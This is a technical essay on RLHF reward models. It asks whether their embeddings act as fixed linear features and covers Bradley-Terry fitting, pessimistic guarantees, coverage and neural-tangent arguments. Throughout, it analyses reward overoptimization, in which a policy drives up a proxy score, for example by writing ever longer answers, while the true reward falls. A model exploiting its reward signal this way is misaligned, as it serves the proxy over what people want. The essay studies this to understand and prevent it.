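# Whether learned reward-model embeddings act as fixed features under policy optimization

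## How a reward model scores a response, and what "fixed" can mean

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model to human preferences. Developers begin by fine-tuning a pretrained model on example answers so that it follows instructions. People then read pairs of responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score. Developers then train the fine-tuned model, now called the policy, to write responses that get high scores. The reward model replaces the human judges in this last step, so errors in its scores also affect what the policy learns.

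Some RLHF theory derives guarantees for the policy by assuming that the reward model represents each response as a list of fixed numerical features, and that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. In practice, the features come from a neural network that developers have usually trained on the same comparisons they use to fit the weights. "Fixed" can mean several things here, and the guarantees depend on the meaning that is hardest to check.

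### From text to a score

A reward model is a language model with a different last layer. The network, a transformer, processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector for each one, called its hidden state, which later layers refine. An ordinary language model uses the final hidden state to predict the next token. To build a reward model, developers replace the prediction layer with a linear layer that has a single output, the response's score. This layer takes the final hidden state at the last token, where the network has processed the whole prompt and response. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this design as the most common implementation.

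Write e(x,y) for that hidden state, the embedding of prompt x and response y, and θ for the weights of the linear layer, the reward head. The score is

r(x,y) = θ′e(x,y),

which multiplies each coordinate of the embedding by a weight and adds up the results. Everything beneath the head is the backbone. In their statistical survey of the field, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list the length of the embedding for several models: 768 numbers for the small GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B, 12,288 for GPT-3. A reward model built on LLaMA 7B therefore reduces an answer of any length to 4,096 numbers, and two answers with the same embedding get the same score whatever the head.

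To train the model, developers need a link between scores and human choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of a preference depend only on the gap between two scores:

P(y_c preferred to y_r) = σ(r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

Here y_c is the response the judge chose and y_r the one the judge rejected. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 about 95 per cent. Training minimizes the average of

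−log σ(r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r))

over the comparisons. The loss falls as chosen responses pull ahead of rejected ones.

Since the score is linear in the embedding, the gap equals θ′[e(x,y_c) − e(x,y_r)]. If the embedding stays fixed during training, fitting the head is a logistic regression on embedding differences, as Liu and colleagues point out, and statisticians know a great deal about how accurately logistic regression recovers its weights. If the backbone trains as well, the regressors change during the fit and that knowledge no longer applies directly. In either case, comparisons identify only differences in reward, because adding any amount that depends only on the prompt to every score would leave the predicted preferences unchanged.

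### Optimizing against the score

Policy training raises the expected score while holding the policy near its starting point. The standard objective is to choose the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)),

where π_ref is the model before this step, usually the instruction-tuned one, and β sets the strength of the restraint. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and it is zero when the two agree. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use this penalty. A simpler way to optimize leaves the policy's weights alone: best-of-N sampling draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score, at a divergence of log N − (N−1)/N. Both methods limit how improbable the output may become under the reference model. Neither directly limits how far the embeddings of the output may travel.

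With enough optimization, the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization. Unlike overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the same task, overoptimization occurs when the policy gets better at its target but the gains no longer reflect what people wanted. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels and then optimized against the proxies. Under best-of-N, the gold reward rose and then fell along the curve α√KL − β·KL, where α and β are fitted constants. Under reinforcement learning, it also rose and then fell, but along a different curve. Adding a KL penalty acted much like stopping early,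 though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. They also show that if the gold reward is normally distributed, a proxy equal to it plus independent, normally distributed noise could not produce the decline, because the gold reward would keep rising with the proxy, only more slowly. Under that assumption, some of the proxy's error must take a different form.

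### Three meanings of "fixed"

In its weakest sense, "fixed" means that the reward model's weights do not change while the policy trains. This is true in the standard pipeline because developers finish the reward model before optimizing against it. But the method in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) keeps adapting the reward model to the policy's current responses. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, periodically retrain it on the original comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the current policy is likely to produce. Both methods update the reward model because a static one grows less accurate as the policy moves away from the responses the reward model was trained on.

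In a stronger sense, a fixed embedding is one that reward training never altered. That holds only when developers freeze the backbone and train the head alone. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimization, does this with a one-billion-parameter Llama model, fitting about a million head weights to 8,000 preference pairs. Its head has a hidden layer, so even there the score is not linear in the embedding. More often, developers train the backbone too. *CRISP* (2026), a study of reward models for cultural propriety, puts a linear head on the last token's hidden state and fully fine-tunes backbone and head together. Liu and colleagues say developers often train reward models for language models end to end. After such training, the hidden state is partly a product of the preference data, and *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) accordingly calls it a "preference representation".

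In the strongest sense, used in theoretical work, "fixed features" means that the feature map is chosen independently of the preference data and that the true reward is linear in it, with one set of weights, on every response the policy may reach. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume a "known and fixed feature function" and a true reward that is linear in it. They say the function usually comes from removing the last layer of the pretrained model. In a footnote, they acknowledge that reward training can also change the features in InstructGPT, OpenAI's early RLHF system, and that they hold them fixed to simplify the analysis.

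The most important assumption is that the reward is linear in the features. Zhu and colleagues prove a guarantee for pessimistic policies, which optimize a deliberately low estimate of the reward. The guarantee depends on how well the comparisons cover the feature directions that matter, and that coverage is informative only if the weights learned on the compared responses are also right for other responses. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) also starts from a known embedding but makes a weaker assumption, that the true reward is an unknown, possibly curved function of it. This calls for a neural network instead of a linear head.

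The true reward can fail to be linear in a frozen embedding. Suppose, as a toy case, that the embedding is just the length ℓ of a response in hundreds of words. Training never changes this embedding, and the reward model stays fixed during policy optimization. Suppose also that people value length up to a point, so the true reward is ℓ − 0.1ℓ², and that the comparisons include only responses of up to 100 words. The best linear head on those responses has a weight of about 0.9, and its error in that range is never more than 0.025. A policy that optimizes this score will write longer and longer answers. At 500 words the true reward peaks at 2.5, while the model gives 4.5. At 1,000 words the true reward is back to zero, while the model gives 9. More comparisons among short answers would make the estimate of the weight more precise but would not reduce the gap at 1,000 words.

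The implication also fails in the other direction, since a fully fine-tuned backbone might learn an embedding in which the true reward is linear. A reward model that matched human judgment everywhere would have such an embedding. Fine-tuning makes the features depend on the data, and it may make the true reward closer to linear in the embedding, or further from it, on responses outside the data.

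With linear features, enough comparisons to determine a few thousand weights would in principle settle the relative reward of every possible response. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) analyse a model without this linearity, in which every response has its own independent reward, so a comparison carries no information about any response outside it. The best attainable gain over the starting policy then grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, however large the KL budget. In experiments with fully fine-tuned proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model, they found that the peak gain followed the predicted curve closely, with an R² of 0.99 for the smallest proxy on noiseless labels (a plain logarithm fits that proxy about as well).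 This is suggestive at most, because they selected among no more than 8,192 samples per prompt, which caps the gain for any proxy, including a perfect one.

### Head error and representation error

Take the embedding as it stands once reward training is over, whether or not the backbone was frozen. Let r* be the true reward and θ* the best head for that embedding. Adding and subtracting the best head's score splits the reward model's error in two:

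r*(x,y) − r(x,y) = e(x,y)′(θ* − θ) + ε(x,y).

The first term, head error, arises because developers estimate the head from a finite set of comparisons. It can be large along directions of the embedding in which the compared responses hardly differed. Feature coverage describes how well the data determine the head along the directions a policy's responses occupy, so it relates to head error. The second term, ε, is representation error, the part of the true reward that no single choice of head weights can express. In the length example, unlimited comparisons of short responses drive head error to zero, but ε at 1,000 words is still −9.

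Which head is best can depend on the set of responses used to judge it. Ackermann and colleagues make this point about the reward model as a whole. Even with unlimited comparisons, the parameters that best fit the initial model's responses are generally not those that best fit the optimized policy's responses, and the two typically coincide only at the first training step. They attribute overoptimization to a shift in inputs combined with a model that cannot represent the true reward. If the true reward were exactly linear in the embedding, a single head would be optimal on both sets of responses.

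A convenient definition of θ* is the head with the lowest expected Bradley-Terry loss on the distribution that supplied the comparisons. If several heads tie because the data never varied along some direction, θ* is the one closest to the true reward on the responses the policy may produce. Error along that direction then counts as head error, which measuring coverage can reveal, and ε includes only the error that more comparisons of the same kind would not fix.

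Some evidence suggests that the choice of responses matters in practice. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports on linear heads over frozen embeddings of images and text. Retraining on verified outputs of the policy made the reward model better at picking captions but worse on a standard preference benchmark. This is expected if no single head works well on both sets of responses. However, the benchmark's labels and the verified captions may also reward different things, in which case the result reflects two different targets rather than one that the embedding fails to express.

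The split itself is older than RLHF. Research on linear bandits, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among actions and observes noisy rewards, has long allowed for a reward that is only nearly linear. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) adds a deviation to the linear model and notes that any deviation lying in the span of the features changes nothing, since different weights absorb it. *Leveraging Good Representations in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2021) writes the mean reward as a linear term plus a bounded non-linear one, the same form as above. The cost of the second term can be considerable. For n rounds, k actions and d features, *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) bounds the total reward lost by a constant times

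√(d·n·log(nk)) + ε·n·√d·log n,

where ε is now the largest deviation from linearity over all actions. Averaged over rounds, the first part fades as data accumulate. The second does not, and it multiplies the deviation by √d, which is 64 for an embedding of 4,096 numbers. A bandit learner gathers its own data and RLHF works from stored comparisons, so the figure does not carry over, but it is a warning against assuming that a small deviation does only small damage.

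*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same decomposition for RLHF. Under assumptions about very wide networks, it approximates the true reward as a linear function of the last-layer embedding plus a "bounded term" (the remainder, ε), and it bases its uncertainty measure on head error alone. It drops the bound on ε when comparing responses because the bound is the same for every response, but ε itself can vary between responses. Any part of ε that depends only on the prompt is harmless, since it shifts the scores of all responses to that prompt equally. But optimization favours responses whose scores are too high relative to other responses, and ε can cause such errors as easily as a badly estimated head can. Whether ε stays small on the responses that optimization favours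 is still an open question.

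## The case for treating the embedding as fixed features

The case for fixed features starts by assuming that ε is zero, so that one head gives the true reward of every response. The only error left is head error, which statistical methods can measure and guard against. Zhu and colleagues proved a guarantee for RLHF under this assumption, and much of the later theory uses the same setting. For example, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) assumes a linear reward on a fixed encoder to relate its regularizer to pessimism, and describes the assumption as consistently used in recent work.

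### The assumptions

Zhu and colleagues assume a known function, corresponding to e(x,y), that maps each prompt and response to a d-dimensional vector of length at most L. The true reward is θ*′e(x,y) for a single weight vector θ* of length at most B, so every reward lies between −LB and LB. They also require the entries of θ* to sum to zero, because with some feature maps, adding a constant to every weight would raise all rewards equally, and comparisons could not reveal the change. People choose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry model with these rewards. Prompts come from a fixed distribution, and developers gather all n comparisons before policy training starts.

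Zhu and colleagues expect the map to come from a pretrained model without its last layer, but their experiments use small synthetic features, so they do not test whether the true reward is linear in such a map. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) suggests the same construction and takes θ* to be the weights of the last layer. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) calls the linearity assumption "partially justified" because many reward models are linear layers on top of pretrained language models. But a linear head makes the learned reward r linear in the embedding regardless of what people prefer, and the theorem needs the true reward r* to be linear in it.

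The linearity assumption is less restrictive than it may sound, because the features can themselves be curved functions of simpler properties. In the earlier length example, the true reward ℓ − 0.1ℓ² becomes exactly linear once ℓ² is a second feature. An embedding of several thousand numbers may well contain many such functions, so defenders of fixed features can reasonably hope that the reward is close to linear in the embedding.

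### From comparisons to an error bar

For the i-th comparison, let z_i be the difference between the embeddings of the two responses. Maximum likelihood picks the head θ̂ with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss on the data. How close θ̂ comes to θ* depends on the matrix

M = (1/n)(z_1z_1′ + … + z_nz_n′) + λI.

The first part is the covariance of the feature differences. It is large along directions in which the paired responses often differed and zero along directions in which they never did. The second part adds a small positive number λ to every direction so that M has an inverse. Zhu and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

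√((θ̂ − θ*)′M(θ̂ − θ*)) ≤ R, where R = C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²).

C is a universal constant, and γ measures how informative a single choice is in the worst case. The left side weights each error in the head by how much the data varied in that direction. A large error in a direction where the comparisons did not vary adds almost nothing to the left side, so the result guarantees accurate weights only where the data could determine them.

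The proof uses the curvature of the loss and its small slope at θ*. As the head moves away from θ* in any direction, the loss curves upward, with curvature at least γ times the average squared difference along that direction. Here γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function σ over the possible score gaps. These never exceed 2LB, so γ = 1/(2 + exp(2LB) + exp(−2LB)). (The lemma's statement has LB in place of 2LB, but the proof uses 2LB.) The slope of the loss at θ* is an average of random terms with mean zero, because θ* gives the correct choice probabilities, and it shrinks roughly as √(d/n). The fitted head has a loss no higher than that of θ*, so the curvature and small slope limit how far it can be from θ*.

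The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality turns this into an error bar on rewards. For any feature vector v,

|v′(θ̂ − θ*)| ≤ R·√(v′M⁻¹v).

The right side is the uncertainty width. The radius R depends on the amount of data, and the square root depends on where v lies relative to the compared responses.

Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so v should be a difference too. Zhu and colleagues therefore subtract a reference vector u from every embedding. In their example, two responses have features (1,1) and (1,0), which differ only in the second coordinate. If u is zero, the width for the first response grows without limit as λ shrinks, because no comparison varies the first coordinate. Setting u to the second response's features keeps the square root at or below 1. As a rule of thumb, they suggest setting u to the most common feature vector in the data, which makes the width an error bar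 on the change in reward from a typical response.

### Optimizing the lower estimate

A small example shows how pessimism uses the width. Suppose there are two features and 1,000 comparisons. The responses differ by one unit along axis 1 in 990 comparisons and by one unit along axis 2 in the other 10. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that λ is zero and M is the plain sum of the terms z_iz_i′, with the radius scaled up by √n to compensate. M has 990 and 10 on its diagonal. Before multiplying by the radius, a unit step has a width of 1/√990, or about 0.032, along axis 1 and 1/√10, or about 0.316, along axis 2.

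Take a radius of 2, and suppose a policy can improve on the reference response in one of two ways:

| Step | Estimated gain | Radius × unit width | Lower estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit along axis 1 | 1.0 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| One unit along axis 2 | 1.2 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

A greedy policy, which maximizes the estimated reward, takes the step along axis 2. A pessimistic policy takes the step along axis 1, as it would for any radius above about 0.7. The larger estimate is based on ten choices, and the gain could have been eliminated if a few of them had gone the other way.

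For a whole policy, Zhu and colleagues apply the same penalty to the average embedding. Let m(π) be the mean of e(x,y) − u over prompts when policy π writes the responses. The pessimistic policy π̂ maximizes

θ̂′m(π) − R·√(m(π)′M⁻¹m(π)).

This equals the policy's expected reward under the least favourable head within the error bar. Averaging before computing the width matters because the same error in the head applies to every prompt. If a policy moves one way along an uncertain direction on half the prompts and the opposite way on the rest, the errors cancel and the penalty along that direction disappears.

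The guarantee compares π̂ with a target policy π†. Write J(π) for the expected true reward of a policy. With probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π†) − J(π̂) ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²) · √(m(π†)′M⁻¹m(π†)).

The first root contains the number of features d, the number of comparisons n, the permitted failure probability δ, the worst-case slope γ, the bound B on the weights and the stabilizer λ. The second root measures how well the comparisons cover the target's average embedding. The target may be the best possible policy, but Zhu and colleagues note that the bound holds for any other as well. (C is larger here than in the bound on the head, since it absorbs a factor of 2.)

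The coverage of π̂ itself does not appear in the bound, which follows from three inequalities. The target's true reward exceeds its lower estimate by at most twice its width. The lower estimate of π̂ is at least as high as the target's, because π̂ maximizes the lower estimate. The true reward of π̂ is at least its own lower estimate, because the error bar contains θ*. Together, these imply that the target's true reward exceeds that of π̂ by at most twice the target's width. Even if optimization moves π̂ into regions the data covers poorly, a high lower estimate there implies a high true reward under the assumptions.

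Guarantees for methods without pessimism typically require much broader data, covering every policy the optimizer might choose, as Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) adds that strict coverage of the whole feature space often fails in practice, and that no method can then identify the true weights exactly. The pessimistic policy doesn't need the exact weights. With the λ that Zhu and colleagues recommend for such cases, a unit step in a direction that no comparison explored carries a penalty proportional to B, however large n becomes, so the policy takes that step only if the estimated gain is large.

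Under these assumptions, no method can do much better. Zhu and colleagues construct problems in which any procedure must lose at least a constant times Λ√(d/n), where Λ is an upper limit on the coverage term, and their upper bound has the same form. The guarantee extends to rankings of several responses, including when each ranking is split into pairs, as in InstructGPT.

The bound is more useful for how it scales than for the values it gives. With rewards between −1 and 1 (so γ is about 0.105), an embedding of 4,096 numbers and 100,000 comparisons, the first root is about 1.9, leaving out λ and the failure probability and before multiplying by C or the coverage term. Since no two rewards differ by more than 2, a bound of that size rules out almost nothing. The bound could be tightened, because d stands in for a sum that counts only the directions in which the compared responses varied appreciably.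 Zhu and colleagues suggest that the features of meaningful text usually lie on a low-dimensional surface. If the data varied in only 100 directions, the same calculation would give 0.3. Another way to reduce the radius is to take it from the estimator's limiting distribution instead of a worst-case bound. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) does this for best-of-N sampling and also finds that the loss falls as 1/√n, with coverage needed only along the optimal trajectory.

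### A greedy policy that more data does not help

To show that pessimism is necessary, Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt, four responses and three features. The true weights are −1, 0.1 and 0.9. All but one of the n comparisons are between responses 1 and 2, and the remaining one is between responses 2 and 3.

| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted score after a misleading choice |
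|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | about 1.5 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | about 1.4 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | about 0.1 |

Response 4 is the best, but it appears in none of the comparisons. The many comparisons between responses 1 and 2 determine the second weight accurately. Only the single comparison between responses 2 and 3 gives information about the first weight. With probability 0.27, the judge prefers response 2, the worse of that pair. Maximum likelihood then makes the first weight as large as the limit on the weights allows, about 1.4 when n is large. Whenever that weight is positive, response 1 scores above response 4 and response 2 scores above response 3, so the greedy policy picks one of the two bad responses and loses at least 1.

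More comparisons between responses 1 and 2 do not help, because the first weight still depends on one choice. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the greedy policy's expected loss stays above 0.1 for every n greater than 1, although the step in their proof that limits the effect of chance applies only when n is above 500. They also simulated the example 100 times at each of several sample sizes between 10 and 500. The fitted head converged in the norm defined by M and the pessimistic policy's loss shrank towards zero, but the greedy policy did not improve.

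Pessimism works here because the error bar on the first weight never narrows. With a radius of 2 on the scale of the two-axis example, responses 1 and 2 both have lower bounds of about −0.6. Response 3 has a lower bound of zero because its features are all zero. Response 4 overtakes response 3 after roughly 400 comparisons between responses 1 and 2, which are enough to bring the width of response 4's error bar below 0.1. Until then, the policy chooses response 3 and loses 0.1 in reward.

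The features in this example are exactly right, so the failure comes entirely from head error. Zhu and colleagues connect this failure to the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. The connection is plausible, but either head error or representation error could make the gold reward fall, and Gao and colleagues' curves do not separate the two.

Developers rarely use a purely greedy policy, however. Zhu and colleagues list this among the limits of their analysis and argue that InstructGPT's penalty for leaving the original policy serves a similar purpose to pessimism, because it keeps the policy where there are data. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that, for the KL-regularized problem, acting directly on the estimated reward is as efficient, up to constants, as earlier methods that relied on optimism or pessimism. Huang and colleagues, by contrast,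 show that KL regularization is too weak to prevent overoptimization. The two results measure performance differently, since the first includes the KL penalty in the objective and the second counts only true reward.

The four-response example shows why the penalty alone may not be enough. The solution to the KL-regularized problem multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(score/β) and rescales. If the reference policy chooses uniformly and β is 1, the resulting policy puts about 80 per cent of its probability on the two bad responses when the scores come from the misleading comparison, against 27 per cent under the true rewards. The penalty does little to discourage responses that the comparisons barely cover if the reference policy already writes them often.

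### Covering directions instead of texts

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^450 responses of 100 tokens each, and human judges will only ever see a negligible share of them. The theory is appealing for language models because, if the reward is linear in fixed features, only the weights of the head have to be learned. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2024) uses this linearity to choose which pairs to send to human labellers, and obtains bounds that depend on the embedding dimension d and the number of queries but not on the number of possible responses.

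A policy can therefore write text unlike anything in the data and still be well covered. Suppose some comparisons differ only in a feature for accuracy and others only in a feature for clarity. No judge has seen an answer that improves on both, but such an answer changes the embedding by the sum of two changes the data did explore, so its width is at most the sum of their widths. Comparisons of recipes would also teach the model to score legal advice, even if the data contained none, if accuracy and clarity move the embedding in the same directions for both topics.

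Coverage is far harder to achieve when it is measured on the texts themselves. Huang and colleagues use a coefficient that averages the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the responses that policy π writes. Probabilities multiply across tokens, so if π makes each token of a 100-token response twice as likely as the reference policy π_ref does, the ratio for that response is 2^100, or about 10^30. The response's embedding might still have moved only a short way along a well-explored direction. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the feature coverage in Zhu and colleagues' bound improves on such ratios, but they note that it is specific to linear models and say that the results do not apply directly to large language models.

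The width also helps in choosing what data to collect, because it shows which directions are uncertain. Zhu and colleagues suggest asking people to compare pairs whose feature difference the existing data cover worst. In the two-axis example, raising the number of comparisons along axis 2 from 10 to 100 would cut the unit width along that axis from 0.316 to 0.1. If the estimated gain stayed at 1.2, the lower estimate would rise to 1.0, and the pessimistic policy would change its choice.

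### What nonlinear rewards cost

Zhu and colleagues do extend the error bound to nonlinear reward models. They replace the features with the gradient of the reward with respect to the weights, which for a linear head is just the embedding. They assume limits α₀ on the size of the reward, α₁ on the length of its gradient and α₂ on its second derivative in the weights. The radius becomes

C·√((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + (λ + α₂/γ + α₁α₂B)B²),

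where γ now depends on α₀ instead of LB. For a linear reward α₂ is zero and the earlier result returns. Otherwise the terms with α₂ remain however much data there is. Suppose B, α₀ and α₁ all equal 1 and α₂ is only 0.01. As n grows and λ shrinks, the radius levels off at about 0.32 times C, a considerable floor when rewards span a range of 2. Zhu and colleagues leave open how to obtain an error that vanishes with more data.

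If the backbone trains, d also counts all its weights, which may number in the billions, rather than only the few thousand in the head. The matrix M then depends on gradients at the true weights, which nobody knows. Zhu and colleagues say their pessimistic algorithm may not be directly usable with a neural network, and they point to heuristic substitutes. In a later version of the paper, they say that finding a valid error bar for an embedding that changes slowly during fine-tuning is an open problem.

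Even the nonlinear theorem assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true reward. Theory for more general classes of reward function makes the same assumption. For example, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) drops linearity but requires the class to contain the true reward.

### Linearity on responses nobody compared

The guarantee's reach beyond the data comes from linearity. Put ε back into the three-part argument, with θ* now the best head for the embedding, and suppose the error bar still contains it. The bound on J(π†) − J(π̂) then gains the term

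E[ε under π†] − E[ε under π̂].

The bound no longer depends on the optimized policy's coverage, but it still depends on the policy's representation error. If π̂ produces responses that the best head scores too highly, ε is negative there and the loss can grow by the full size of that error. M doesn't measure this error because it contains only embeddings. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the corresponding contrast in offline reinforcement learning, where a learner works from stored data. Pessimism makes a policy too cautious when the features are right but coverage is poor. If the features are wrong, the learner confidently fits the wrong function even with excellent coverage, and neither pessimism nor more data can fix it.

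In the length example, suppose judges make 1,000 comparisons between responses whose lengths are spread evenly from zero to 100 words, and the radius is again 2. The error bar on the reward of a 100-word response, relative to an empty one, is about 0.15 whether the features are ℓ and ℓ² or ℓ alone. At 1,000 words, the correct features, ℓ and ℓ², give an error bar of about 54 because their effects are hard to tell apart in short responses, and a pessimistic policy would avoid responses that long. With ℓ alone, the error bar is about 1.5. The length-only model estimates a reward of 9, so its lower estimate is about 7.5, but the true reward is zero. With 100 times as many comparisons, its error bar shrinks to about 0.15 and its lower estimate rises to almost 8.9.

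## The neural-tangent argument for fine-tuned reward models

Zhu and colleagues' guarantee requires a feature map that exists before anyone collects the preference data. A fine-tuned reward model does not obviously have one, because training the backbone changes the embedding. According to the neural-tangent argument, if training changes the weights only slightly, the score is close to a linear function of those changes, with features that depend only on the weights before training. These features meet the requirement, provided the true reward is also linear in them. There are far more of them than there are coordinates in the last-layer embedding, and most of the difficulty in applying the argument to RLHF comes from the features that the last layer leaves out.

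### Expanding the score around the starting weights

Write w for the backbone's weights, e(x,y;w) for the embedding they produce, and θ₀ and w₀ for the head and backbone at the start of reward training. A first-order Taylor expansion of the score θ′e(x,y;w) around that point gives

θ₀′e(x,y;w₀) + (θ − θ₀)′e(x,y;w₀) + θ₀′∇_w e(x,y;w₀)(w − w₀).

The first two terms combine, which leaves

r(x,y) ≈ θ′e(x,y;w₀) + θ₀′∇_w e(x,y;w₀)(w − w₀).

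The first term applies the trained head to the original embedding. The second applies the starting head to the first-order change in the embedding caused by the change in the backbone's weights, where ∇_w e is the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to those weights. The expansion drops the product of the two changes, (θ − θ₀)′∇_w e(x,y;w₀)(w − w₀), and the curvature of the embedding in w.

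The length example from earlier shows how fine-tuning can use the second term to add a feature that the starting embedding lacks, while the model stays linear in its weights. Suppose the embedding is ℓ + wℓ², where ℓ is again the length in hundreds of words, so the score is θ(ℓ + wℓ²). Training starts at θ₀ = 1 and w₀ = 0, where the embedding is ℓ alone. The expanded score is θℓ + wℓ², which has two features, ℓ and ℓ². Setting θ = 1 and w = −0.1 gives the true reward ℓ − 0.1ℓ² exactly.

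### When training stays close to linear

The neural tangent kernel measures the similarity of two inputs by the inner product of the network's weight gradients at them. For a reward model, the kernel of two responses a and b is

K(a,b) = e(a)′e(b) + [θ₀′∇_w e(a)][θ₀′∇_w e(b)]′,

with everything evaluated at the starting weights. The first part comes from the head's weights and the second from the backbone's. Suppose people chose response c over response d, and the model gave that choice probability p. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η then changes the score of any response a by about

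η(1 − p)[K(a,c) − K(a,d)].

In the length example, suppose people prefer a 100-word answer to a 50-word one. The bracket is 1.25 for a 100-word response and 80 for a 1,000-word response, so this one comparison of short answers raises the 1,000-word response's score 64 times as much as the 100-word response's. The backbone contributes 75 of the 80, and the head only 5.

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) give two conditions for describing a whole training run this way. The first-order expansion must predict each change in the output, and the gradient at each input must stay close to its value before training. They call the second condition "fixed features", but it concerns only the network's gradients and does not require the true reward to be linear in them.

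Both conditions hold in the limit of infinite width for a network with suitably scaled random weights. A wide network has so many weights that a tiny change in each is enough to fit the data. *Neural Contextual Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2020) gives the rates for a network of width m. The weights need to move a distance proportional to 1/√m, while the gradient's length grows as √m, so the output can change by a fixed amount however wide the network is. The error of the expansion shrinks as m^(−1/6), apart from a logarithmic factor, so halving it takes about 64 times the width.

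Such rates lead to very large width requirements. *Neural Variance-aware Dueling Bandits with Deep Representation and Shallow Exploration* (Oh, Park and Paik, 2025) compares the widths that several proofs require for learning over T rounds. Xu and colleagues' proof requires a width of order T³ with directly observed rewards. For pairwise preferences, Oh and colleagues require T⁶, an improvement on the T¹⁴ that they attribute to *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024), which estimates a reward network from preferences alone. At 1,000 rounds, these widths are roughly 10⁹, 10¹⁸ and 10⁴², compared with an embedding length of 4,096 for LLaMA 7B. The theorems therefore do not directly apply to networks of realistic size. However, the requirements are sufficient conditions and probably far from tight, so they do not show that real networks fail to train linearly.

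Language models also start from pretrained weights instead of random ones. Malladi and colleagues extend the theory to this case by assuming that the pretrained model almost solves the new task already. Formally, as the width grows, the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output must go to zero for every training example. Fine-tuning then needs to adjust the model only slightly, and they prove that it satisfies both conditions.

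Reward models do not fit this assumption well. Malladi and colleagues point out that a task with a new, randomly initialized head cannot meet it, because pretraining does not determine what the head should output. If the reward head starts at zero, every pair of responses has equal scores, and the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the score gap is −1/2 at any width. Developers could avoid a new head by taking the score from the pretrained model's own predictions, for example by asking whether the answer is good and comparing the scores for "yes" and "no". Human disagreement would still be an obstacle, because if people sometimes choose c over d and sometimes d over c, the sizes of the two derivatives add up to 1, so they cannot both go to zero.

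Zhang and colleagues cite work by Malladi and colleagues as a sign that infinite-width assumptions are reasonable for language models. However, Zhang and colleagues' reward model adds a new projection layer, and the theorem in the cited work does not cover that case. The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so such a reward model might still train almost linearly, but this has to be tested. On the classification tasks that Malladi and colleagues measured, some fine-tuning runs were almost linear and others were not.

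The optimizer matters less for this argument. Zhang and colleagues train with AdamW, a variant of Adam, which rescales each weight's gradient. For early training with Adam, Malladi and colleagues derive a different kernel, which uses only the signs of one of the two gradients. Adam would then reach a different solution from plain gradient descent, but the score is still linear in the same gradient features as long as the expansion is accurate.

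### The matching features are the full gradient

In the expansion, the features that multiply the weight changes are the derivatives of the score at the start:

g(x,y) = (e(x,y;w₀), θ₀′∇_w e(x,y;w₀)).

Let g be the gradient of the reward model's output with respect to all its parameters. The entries of g for the last-layer weights are the last-layer embedding. For LLaMA 7B, g has roughly seven billion more entries for the other parameters. If the neural-tangent argument justifies treating a fine-tuned reward model as linear, the model is linear in the features g, so the uncertainty width should also use g.

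NeuralUCB, a bandit algorithm that Zhou, Li and Gu (2020) introduced in *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration*, does this. In each round it sees several options, predicts their rewards with a neural network, and picks the one with the highest sum of prediction and uncertainty width. It then observes the reward and retrains. The width is a multiple of √(g′Z⁻¹g/m), where g is the gradient over all the network's weights and Z adds up gg′/m over the options chosen so far, plus λI. (The algorithm recomputes the gradient as the network trains, and the proof shows that it stays close to its starting value.)

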